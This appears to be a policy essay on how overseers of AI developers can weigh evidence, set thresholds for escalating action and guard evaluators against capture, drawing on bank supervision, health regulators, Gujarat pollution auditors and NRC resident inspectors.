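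### When the ratios are guesses

A different overseer could reasonably choose other ratios for the same evidence:

| View of the evidence | Slow answers | Employee's story | Withheld release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original guesses | 2 | 3 | 0.4 | 37.5% |
| More trusting | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 16% |
| More suspicious | 3 | 5 | 0.7 | 72% |

If the starting probability could also be anything from 10% to 40%, the result could range from 8% to 88%. An overseer who told a developer's board there was a 37.5% chance of failure would be claiming far more precision than the evidence allows.

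This is the main argument for a structured written judgement in place of numbers. A developer can dispute a ratio endlessly, because no data exist to settle it, whereas it can answer a written reason with a document. Experienced investigators may also notice things that they can describe but not convert into a ratio. A written judgement might take two pages and contain:

- the overseer's suspicion, stated so that a record could prove it wrong;
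- each signal, with the person or record it came from;
- the best innocent explanation, and what else the overseer would expect to see if it were true;
- the evidence that the safety function works;
- the step the overseer recommends, and what would make it go further or stop.

In the example, the former employee may have described pressure only because they were bitter about losing a promotion. The overseer can check by asking other people who left the same team, who probably wouldn't describe similar pressure if bitterness were the explanation.

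The US Federal Reserve has suggested a related exercise for bank supervisors, the "pre-mortem". An AI overseer could assume that the developer's next release has caused a disaster and write a short account of how the safety staff approved the release. The overseer could then check which parts of the account have already happened. This helps with dangers that have produced no signal yet, which multiplying ratios cannot detect.

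Prose has weaknesses too. One reader may take "serious concerns" to mean a probability of 20% and another 80%, and in a well-written page the writer can easily count one employee's story twice. Prose judgements are also hard to check afterwards. If an overseer instead gives a 30% probability in each of 20 cases, about six should turn out to be real failures. It is probably best to make the written judgement the official record and add a range of probabilities at the end. Working out the range forces the overseer to ask where each signal came from and shows which uncertain fact matters most.

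### How sure to be before acting

An overseer can act before it is sure that a safety function has failed. How sure it should be depends on how bad it would be to act against a safety function that works (a false alarm) compared with failing to act against one that has failed (a miss).

Let p be the probability that the safety function has failed, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the overseer acts, it makes a mistake only when the safety function works, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

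p > F / (F + M)

A needless document request costs a few hours of staff time. A needless halt can cost a developer a great deal of money and the overseer much of its credibility. With illustrative costs, the thresholds are:

| Action | Cost of a false alarm to cost of a miss | Act when the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Document request | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| Special review | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Halt | 1 to 1 | 50% |

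At 37.5%, the overseer should request documents and open a special review, but should not halt the developer's work. The more trusting estimate of 16% leads to the same two actions, as does every estimate between 10% and 50%, so the overseer can often decide to open a review without first determining the ratios. Only the decision to halt depends on whether the more suspicious estimate is right.

A review can also resolve most of that disagreement. Suppose it finds serious faults 80% of the time if the safety function has failed and 10% of the time if it works. Finding them would raise the probability of failure from 37.5% to about 83%, well above the threshold for a halt. Finding none would lower it to about 12%. That is still slightly above the threshold for a review, but a second review of the same kind would probably miss the same faults, so the overseer would do better to go back to cheaper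 checks.

A miss can be as bad on average as a false alarm, even though a catastrophe is far worse than a late product, because most failures of a safety function do not end in catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would be 20 times as bad as a needless halt, and a halt would prevent one in 5% of the cases where the safety function has failed. On average, a miss is then exactly as bad as a false alarm (20 × 0.05 = 1). If the model is unusually dangerous and the figure is 20% instead of 5%, a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for halting then falls to 20%, so an overseer who puts the probability of failure at 37.5% should halt.

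A short halt also needs less evidence than a long one. Holding a release for two weeks may prevent much the same harm as stopping it indefinitely, provided the review can finish in that time. If the hold costs a tenth as much, its threshold would be about 9% with the original costs. An overseer with the power to delay a release should therefore usually do so while it investigates a serious suspicion.

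The formula leaves out some difficulties. It compares each action with doing nothing and counts only the harm the action would prevent, and a halt that moves the same work to a less careful company prevents very little. False alarms also become more damaging as they accumulate, because a developer that has answered ten pointless requests will put less effort into the eleventh.

### Six steps, and who can take them

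An overseer can arrange its possible responses as a ladder, with the cheapest and easiest to reverse at the bottom:

| Step | What the overseer does | Who can use it on an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks a named person to explain one thing by a set date | Anyone with access, though few can insist on an answer |
| Document request | Asks for the records of a particular decision | The European Commission by law; board committees, auditors and embedded evaluators as far as their terms allow |
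| Special review | Has a team recheck several decisions and interview staff | A board committee can commission one; auditors and evaluators need a contract that lets them widen their scope; the Commission can have experts evaluate a model |
| Required remedy | Names a fault and a deadline for repairing it | The Commission; a board committee with its company's backing; California can impose fines when a developer breaks its own framework |
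| Withdrawal of reliance | Stops accepting the company's own ratings and has outsiders make them | The Commission can evaluate a model itself; an auditor can refuse to rely on the company's tests but cannot make anyone else do the same |
| Halt | Stops a release, a training run or internal use | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model; a board committee can halt work only if the board has given it that power |

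The Commission is the only overseer with legal powers near the top of the ladder. But recalling a model from European customers would not necessarily stop the developer's staff from using it internally, and the breach of Hugging Face came from an internal test. In the United States, neither SB 53 nor the White House Accord gives any outsider the power to halt a model. The board committees that companies are forming under the Accord could fill part of this gap, so the most important thing to check in a committee's terms is whether it can stop a launch without the chief executive's consent.

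Embedded evaluators can use the lower steps faster than anyone else because they are already inside the company. At the higher steps, they have to rely on publication. METR can tell the public that Anthropic has not fixed a fault, but it cannot set a deadline for the repair. Publishing is also hard to undo, so an evaluator should normally take a concern to the company's board committee before publishing.

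Withdrawing reliance on a developer's internal safety judgement is important because a release can still go ahead under someone else's judgement. This suits a developer whose safety staff have come to put the company's interests ahead of safety but whose next model may be harmless. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that withdrawing reliance works only if the overseer has people ready to take over the work.

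An overseer can skip steps when a case is urgent. If it learns that a developer is about to release a model without promised safeguards, it should immediately order a halt or ask someone who can. In less urgent cases, each request should include a deadline and say what the overseer will do if the company misses it. This gives the company a reason to answer, and the overseer's staff don't have to debate the next step from scratch.

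### Silicon Valley Bank

US bank supervisors had a complete escalation ladder and still moved too slowly. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life sciences companies and tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put most of its new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's bank regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

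The Federal Reserve, which had been SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work in April 2023. Its *Executive Summary* blames SVB's directors and managers for failing to manage the bank's risks, and the supervisors for failing to make them do so quickly enough. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

A Federal Reserve examiner can start with a spoken remark or a written advisory. The next step is a formal finding, called a "matter requiring attention" or, if it is urgent, a "matter requiring immediate attention". Supervisors can then lower the bank's rating or draw up a memorandum of understanding that commits the bank to fixing the problems. Formal enforcement is the last step. The Federal Reserve published a dated list of 31 findings. Twelve of them required immediate attention, and five of those had been open for more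 than a year. One dated from June 2020.

The supervisors' response to the most serious problems took a similar course:

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | SVB managed its interest rate risk badly | Gave advice in three annual examinations, but made no formal finding until November 2022 |
| November 2021 | The bank had basic weaknesses in how it planned for withdrawals | Made six findings, but changed no rating until August 2022 |
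| Late 2021 | Its governance might deserve a failing grade | Postponed the decision, because another team had recently rated the bank satisfactory |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals | Accepted the bank's description of the shortfall as "operational" |
| August 2022 | Its governance was deficient | Lowered the rating and planned a memorandum of understanding |
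| December 2022 | Clients had withdrawn $49 billion, net, that year | Sent a warning to senior officials |
| March 2023 | The bank was failing | Still had the memorandum in draft |

The memorandum took more than seven months to draft and never reached the bank. Four groups of officials had to work on it, and they delayed it further while they considered whether the next examinations would give them more to include.

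Some of the bank's conduct had a high likelihood ratio. SVB had exceeded its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by changing its model's assumptions, which lowered the measured risk without changing the real risk. It also chose less cautious assumptions for its withdrawal tests after failing them. A well-run bank sometimes corrects a model, but it would seldom correct two in the same year, both after bad results and both in ways that made the results look better. The invented AI developer did much the same thing when it removed five solved tasks from its hacking test.

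The 31 open findings were a weaker signal than their number suggests, because only seven dealt directly with withdrawals or interest rates. Many of the others concerned computer systems. A long list can keep both the company and its supervisor busy while the most dangerous problem is left for later. An overseer should mark the two or three findings that could lead to disaster and track them separately.

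Supervisors told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof, although no written policy required either. In 2021, they told SVB to expect a memorandum about its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not support it. The Federal Reserve describes a perceived need for "ironclad assessments" of what had already gone wrong, at the expense of judging what could go wrong.

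The threshold formula shows why this standard was a mistake. A supervisor who waits to be 95% sure acts as if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss. For a memorandum that asks a bank to repair its risk management, the true ratio was surely closer to the reverse. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) reports that the failures of SVB and Signature Bank, which happened in the same month, cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion. A high standard of proof protects companies from arbitrary officials and makes sense for a step that could ruin a company, but the supervisors applied it to mild steps, where a false alarm would have done little harm.

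SVB's supervisors also gave too much weight to an earlier rating. The team that took over in 2021 inherited the view that SVB was a solid bank, and found it hard to lower a grade that colleagues had only just given. But a rating given before a company triples in size is weak evidence about the company afterwards. An AI overseer should let earlier good ratings influence its starting probability, but give them less weight after rapid growth or a reorganisation. It should not ask its staff to disprove them.

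The reasons for the delay are still disputed. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive approach introduced from 2018. According to the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, the Fed later hired an outside firm, Starling, because the Fed considered the first review rushed and narrow. The Fed announced Starling's initial findings in September 2026. The Tribune's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* reports that supervisors knew or should have known of the main weaknesses by March 2022. Starling blames a long-standing culture of risk aversion and confusion about who could decide, and says the 2018 changes did not cause the delay.

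Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the new review of trying to "rewrite history", according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). She had earlier questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its approach. The full report was not public when the findings came out, so outsiders could not check them.

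Starling's view has some earlier support. In 2011, the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed 35 failed banks and noted that many examiners had identified the main risks but acted too late. The 2018 changes cannot explain those delays, though they may have made later ones worse. The two reviews of SVB were commissioned under officials who disagree about deregulation, yet both found that supervisors saw the problems and hesitated, so this is the finding an AI overseer can most safely rely on.

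GAO found that the Federal Reserve's rules for moving from a finding to enforcement were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria. GAO asked for clearer rules in March 2024, and in August 2026 Federal Reserve staff were still evaluating their procedures. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature Bank, moved faster. Since August 2023, its examiners have had to consider escalating any concern that a bank has repeated or left uncorrected by the end of an examination cycle. GAO pointed out that examiners could consider escalating a concern and still not do so, and the FDIC said it intended to make escalation the expected response.

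An AI overseer could adopt the stricter version from the start. A finding still open at its deadline would automatically move up one step unless a named official wrote down a reason to wait. The official should be able to grant extra time, since some repairs are slow for good reasons. But the overseer should count these extensions the way it counts a developer's exceptions to its own rules. Deadlines should also fall before the developer's next major release, because a letter that takes seven months to draft could easily arrive after the company has replaced the model it concerns.

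US law requires bank supervisors to take stronger measures as a bank's capital falls. GAO has criticised this rule since the 1990s because capital often falls only after other signs have worsened, and it wants Congress to add earlier triggers such as poor management. An AI overseer that escalated only after an accident would also act too late, so missing safety tests or repeated late answers would make better triggers.

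### Pooling concerns between overseers

An overseer that is willing to act may still have too little of the evidence. Several British health and social care regulators had this problem because one body licenses doctors, another licenses nurses and a third inspects hospitals. The Care Quality Commission's *Joint statement on emerging concerns protocol* (2018) announced that eight regulators and other bodies had signed an agreement in July 2018 to share worries earlier. The agreement, called the Emerging Concerns Protocol, now has 13 signatories. It has no legal force, and each signatory keeps its own powers.

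A signatory can use the protocol for any concern, however small. It first deals with any immediate danger, then considers which of the others might know something or need to know. If sharing seems worthwhile, it calls a meeting of people senior enough to commit their organisations, known as a Regulatory Review Panel. They compare what they have and agree on one or more of four outcomes:

- no further action, because someone is already dealing with the risk;
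- referral to another body, such as the police;
- more work to gather information, with a date for the next meeting;
- regulatory action, which they may carry out together.

The organisation that calls the meeting chairs it and records the result in a shared log, even when nothing follows.

The Care Quality Commission gives an example. At a conference, a senior doctor told an adviser from the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, that their hospital's surgical packs were often incomplete. Some instruments tended to come apart during operations, and the supplier also served other hospitals. The Council had no power over equipment, so it called the Care Quality Commission, which was already inspecting that hospital. At a panel meeting, the nursing regulator shared what it knew. Those present agreed to inform the regulators of workplace safety and medical devices. The meeting took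 less than 45 minutes, and the Commission acted soon afterwards.

The signatories believe this prevented harm to patients across the country, but that is their own account of a case they chose. The hospital's managers already knew about the packs, and the doctor had had trouble with them for months. The regulators moved quickly once they knew, but they found out only because the doctor met the right person at a conference.

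Pooling weak signals can justify a review that no single signal would. Suppose three overseers each start with a 5% probability that a developer's safety function has failed, and each holds one independent signal with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each would reach about 9.5%, just under the 10% threshold for a special review, so none would act. Together, the signals have a ratio of 8, which raises the probability to about 30%. If two of the signals came from the same employee and so counted as one, the probability would be about 17%, which still justifies a review.

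Overseers that pool concerns need to know whether those concerns come from the same source, and protecting sources makes this difficult. Under the protocol, signatories should not share any document, even a redacted one, that might identify someone who wants to stay anonymous. An overseer can instead ask each source, at the first meeting, whether they have told anyone else. It can then tell the other overseers, without naming the source, that its concern may overlap with theirs.

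AI oversight has a similar division of knowledge and power. Embedded evaluators see the most of what happens inside a developer but cannot order it to do anything. The European Commission has broad powers to do so, but it sees mainly what companies send it. Suppose METR noticed that a company's safety team kept getting its models late, and the Commission had just received an unusually thin risk report from the same company. Each might think its own evidence too weak to pursue. If they shared it in a 45-minute call, the combined evidence could be enough to justify a formal request for documents.

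Confidentiality terms could easily prevent an evaluator from reporting a concern. A contract between an evaluator and a developer should therefore name the public authorities and board committee with which the evaluator may share a concern without first asking the company. The evaluator can usually describe the concern without revealing a trade secret. For example, the Commission can ask why testers had only five days without knowing how the model works.

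## Keeping the overseer independent

An evaluator may be reluctant to take a concern to the European Commission, even when its contract allows this, because it may have worked for months beside the people it would be reporting. Much of what an overseer learns about a safety function depends on conversation and trust, and the relationships that develop can gradually skew its conclusions towards the developer's interests.

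### How close contact can lead to capture

An evaluator without legal powers sees only what the developer agrees to show it, so it has a reason to avoid offending the developer. METR and Redwood Research admitted that a similar worry influenced how they wrote up the Hugging Face breach.

Evaluators and safety staff may have studied the same subjects and read the same research. This helps them understand each other quickly, but it can also lead them to miss the same problems. If both assume that a competitor will release a similar model within weeks, neither will ask whether a delay might have been worthwhile.

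The developer may be an evaluator's most likely next employer. Even without a job offer, an evaluator who hopes to work there has a reason not to embarrass the developer's managers.

Gratitude is harder to guard against because it comes from something good. An engineer who admits a mistake in confidence has done the evaluator a favour, and the evaluator can feel ungrateful for responding with a harsh finding. The evaluator can reduce this problem by asking a colleague who has never met the engineer to decide how serious the mistake was.

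All of this can happen to honest people. Changing who chooses evaluators, who pays them and who checks their work is therefore more useful than telling them to be objective, which will achieve little.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to submit yearly environmental audits since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. On paper the rules were strict. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

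Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

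- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept them.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, not from the plant.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

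Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would probably attract less attention than a very clean result. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Average pollution from the plants also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely plants differ). If pollution followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

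Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. They probably depend on one another. Back-checks do little if auditors can still attract clients by being known as lenient, and random assignment does little if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements. The old three-year limit had not prevented widespread false reporting, which suggests that rotation is weak protection when the client can choose the next auditor.

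### What AI auditors could copy

Under the White House Accord, each developer hires its own auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest of Gujarat's changes to copy because it works even with very few auditors. The six signatories could pay into a fund, and a trustee independent of them could set the fees and pay the auditors. The Gujarat researchers raised the money for their pool themselves, so they did not test whether companies would agree to contribute.

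Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on making auditors less financially dependent on the companies they audit. They also propose mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and standard terms that would stop a developer from shopping for a favourable auditor. An auditor could disclose what share of its income comes from each developer, counting free computing power as income.

The share matters because an overseer has more to lose by offending a large client. Duflo and colleagues cite research on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by the companies appeared to have more business at stake.

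Back-checks could also work with a small number of auditors, but an AI auditor makes far fewer findings than a pollution auditor takes readings. If an auditor falsifies ten findings and a second team rechecks a random fifth of all the auditor's findings, the team has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the ten (1 − 0.8^10). If the auditor softens only two, the chance is 36%, and rechecking half of all the findings would raise it to 75%. The second team should have nothing to gain from the result. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the back-checks belonged to a class of auditors that never competed to audit these plants. A government institute could do the back-checks for AI.

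Extra pay for accuracy suits findings that another team can check, such as a test score or the date testers received a model. Using it for judgements about whether staff feel free to object would be a mistake, because if two teams earn more when they agree, each has a reason to give the answer most likely to match the other's.

Assigning auditors to AI developers at random would require a larger pool of auditors than exists now. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can examine a leading AI developer. Some of them specialise in one kind of risk or already work for the developer. If only two are suitable, a developer can easily stay on good terms with both. For now, a regulator or an independent board committee could choose the auditor, and the auditor could randomly assign its staff to developers.

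New firms would enlarge the pool of auditors, but one looking for its first client may be especially lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

### Deference at the New York Fed

An overseer can be captured even if the company doesn't pay it. Bank examiners at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York work for the central bank, not for the banks they supervise. In 1997 the New York Fed hired David Beim, a former banker, to study how it could examine banks better. He recommended that examiners spend more time understanding each bank's business and monitor it continuously, instead of relying on a single year-end examination. Beim (2014) told the Senate he believed this advice had significantly affected how examiners worked.

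In 2009, after the financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked Beim to investigate its supervision. Eight senior staff members helped Beim, according to Common Dreams' *Inside New York Fed* (2014), which reprints an article by the news organisation ProPublica.

Beim's report described examiners who were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Managers wanted consensus, and several layers of review watered down findings. Some interviewees thought supervisors had "paid excessive deference to banks" and had been less forceful as a result. Muckraker Farm's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), which carries part of the same article, calls this culture "groupthink".

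Beim's earlier advice may have helped examiners understand the banks but also brought them closer to the people they supervised. His report does not show whether closer contact caused the deference. Embedded AI evaluators face the same trade-off. Spending every day with the developer's staff teaches them more than outsiders learn, but it may also bring them closer to the people they evaluate.

The New York Fed deserves credit for commissioning such a critical report. A public dispute over whether it had acted on the report began in September 2014, when ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs until the Fed dismissed her in 2012. Segarra said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that Goldman lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest.

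The New York Fed rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision. It said it had dismissed Segarra for her performance, not for her concerns about a bank. At a Senate hearing that November, Hockett (2014), a financial regulation specialist who had worked with the New York Fed's legal department, said the press reports pointed to possible shortcomings in how it had carried out recommendations such as Beim's.

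The recordings can't settle why Segarra lost her job. Managers are entitled to overrule a new examiner, who may be wrong, and someone who records their own dispute chooses which conversations to keep. But Muckraker Farm reports that Segarra offered to go through her evidence with senior staff and to accept being overruled once she had submitted her findings. Her superiors did not accept the offer.

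An AI overseer's normal procedure should be for the evaluator to file the finding first. A manager who disagrees then writes a separate decision that gives reasons and leaves the original unchanged. The manager may often be right, but with both documents on file, a later reviewer can check whether managers overrule evaluators mainly when a finding would embarrass the developer.

### Inspectors who live near the plant

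The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since 1978. These resident inspectors normally live nearby and see the same plant staff every day, which makes them the closest precedent for embedded AI evaluators. Congress worried early on that this frequent contact would make the inspectors lose their objectivity.

The NRC's main safeguard has been a limit on how long an inspector can stay at one plant. Callan (1997), in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity*, gives the history up to the seven-year limit. Safford (2025), in *Staff Requirements*, records the latest change:

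| Date | Limit | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Recruit and keep inspectors |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | Avoid losing experienced inspectors |
| 1988 | 5 years | Bring in a fresh view |
| From about 1998 | 7 years, at first as a trial | Save money on relocation |
| 2025 | 10 years | Fill vacant posts |

None of the extensions was based on evidence that inspectors stay objective longer than the NRC had thought. Callan reported that the five-year limit appeared to have helped but gave no measure of objectivity, so the benefit of a short posting and the risk of a long one are both unknown.

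The loss of expertise from rotation is a little clearer. In 1983 GAO noted that inspectors took one to two years to get to know a plant fully. They would therefore be fully proficient for 33–67% of a three-year posting, 60–80% of a five-year one and 80–90% of a ten-year one. Extending the limit from seven years to ten adds only four to nine percentage points, so the case for the latest change depends mostly on recruitment. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (2025) argued that making inspectors move at least every seven years made the posts hard to fill.

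The NRC also loses experience for other reasons. In the 1997 financial year, 39 of about 175 resident inspectors left the programme, twice the rate of three years earlier. Of these, 22 took other jobs at the NRC and 17 left the agency. That November, residents below senior rank had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years, compared with about 2.5 if everyone had served a full five years. Some may have left early because they expected a forced move, but Callan did not count how many.

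Other safeguards sacrifice less expertise. NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022) discourages inspectors from joining social activities that involve plant employees, and requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff or contractors. NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* calls for managers to watch each inspector at work at least once a year and record the inspector's objectivity in the annual review. Resident inspectors also spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. When a new inspector takes over a post, the NRC normally allows about three months of overlap with the old one.

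The NRC's rules define objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism. This definition is useful for an AI overseer because an evaluator anxious to look independent may treat every innocent explanation as an excuse.

The NRC also bans certain employees from owning shares in some nuclear companies. Its Office of the Inspector General (2025), which is independent of the agency's management, began investigations after 11 employees reported owning prohibited shares. In the cases it had finished, it concluded that the employees had broken the rule, but found no evidence that they had played a substantial part in matters involving those companies. A rule that depends on self-reporting will miss people who keep quiet, so an AI overseer should check its staff's holdings as well as ask about them.

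Posting limits can also have loopholes. The inspector general investigated a complaint about an inspector whose second posting was at a plant next to their first, with the same owner. The complaint alleged that the inspector had spent the years between postings working on matters involving that owner. The inspector general found no breach of policy, but thought one of the jobs in between might have looked like such work, and criticised inconsistent guidance. Since 2024, NRC managers can approve repeat postings at the same plant, even consecutive ones. An AI overseer should therefore limit the total time a person spends working on one developer, whatever their job title.

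Rotating inspectors doesn't protect their managers from industry influence. In August 2019, managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) met privately with industry representatives, who asked them to stop experiments on a type of electrical fault. A manager stopped the experiments the same day. The manager said the test procedures were inadequate, which would have been a good reason, but the NRC later ran the experiments with essentially the same procedures. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found that repeating them cost about $377,000.

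Outside review doesn't always settle a disagreement. After a backup cooling system leaked at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in July 2020, the inspector general of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated claims that the agency had inspected the system poorly. Noozhawk's *NRC Didn't Properly Inspect Diablo Canyon Equipment Ahead of Leak* reports the inspector general's conclusion that the NRC had missed insulation that had long been in poor condition. The NRC replied that metal-jacketed insulation had hidden the corrosion, and that there was no evidence its inspectors should have found it. The review still forced the NRC to defend its inspections in public, with reasons that other experts could examine.

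The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now relying more on its resident inspectors. *NRC adopts ROP updates* (American Nuclear Society, 2026) reports that changes adopted in March 2026 keep at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant but are expected to reduce visits by regional inspectors. Combined with ten-year postings, this means plants will see fewer inspectors who are new to them. An AI overseer that cuts its visiting teams to save money should shorten its resident inspectors' postings so that developers still see new inspectors.

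### Jobs, publication and the end of access

Rotation should be easier for AI evaluators than for nuclear inspectors. OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco, so an evaluator could move between them without moving house. A team of six could replace two people a year, which would limit each posting to three years and always leave four people who know the company. Developers would worry about evaluators taking secrets to a competitor, so evaluators might need to spend some months on other work between postings.

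Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Someone who leaves OpenAI for an evaluator may have to judge decisions they helped to make, and someone about to join OpenAI may want to please it. But a two-year ban on changing jobs would discourage good people from becoming evaluators, and there are already too few. It would be more practical to bar new recruits from assessing their former employer for a year or two, and to stop evaluators from assessing a developer as soon as they begin discussing a job there. The second rule should cover informal approaches, since an evaluator may think about a job long before applying.

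Evaluators also need some protection when they want to publish something the developer dislikes. Neither METR's terms at Anthropic nor Apollo's at OpenAI prevent evaluators from softening a report before the developer sees it. Evaluators could deposit their first full draft with the board committee or another trusted body. The developer could still remove trade secrets from the published version, and that body could check what else had changed.

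A nuclear plant's owner cannot send a resident inspector away for writing a harsh report. AI evaluators who work by agreement don't have this protection. A developer can get rid of them without cancelling the contract, by letting it expire or by no longer inviting them to meetings.

A contract can discourage the developer from ending the evaluators' access early. It could require 90 days' notice and a public reason, and allow the evaluators to publish a closing report using what they have already seen. An independent board committee should decide on renewal, because the executives whose decisions the evaluators have criticised have a conflict of interest. The evaluators' employer should also have enough other work to survive losing the contract. If one developer provides 60% of its income, the evaluators may be too worried about losing the contract to use their right to publish.

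### Signs that an overseer is losing its independence

Evaluators can look for capture in their own drafts. Suppose internal review changed the substance of 16 findings in a year and made 14 of them milder. Those changes may be harmless, but to check, the evaluators could give the original drafts and the evidence to experts who have never worked with the developer. If the experts would have softened only five, the evaluators should ask who requested the other changes and why.

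An evaluator whose findings never surprise the developer may also have a problem. Before each report, the evaluator could ask the developer's safety team to list the faults it already knows about. If every finding in three successive reports was already listed, the evaluator has probably been looking only where the developer pointed. A very good safety team might also have known about every fault, so the evaluator should next examine a few decisions chosen at random.

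Smaller habits can also show that evaluators are losing their independence. They may start saying "we" when they mean the developer, drop a question because they know it will annoy someone, or accept an explanation from a friendly engineer that they would have checked if it had come from a stranger. A colleague who evaluates a different developer could sit in on their meetings for a week each year and write down what seems odd.

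A stronger test is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person in charge secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. With a board committee's permission, someone could remove a signature from an old release file, keep the original safe, and wait for the evaluators' report. If the report doesn't mention the missing signature, the committee should read the evaluators' working notes to see whether they noticed it. If they didn't, they need more time or better methods. If they did, the committee should find out whether they left it out to protect the developer or because they thought one signature didn't matter.
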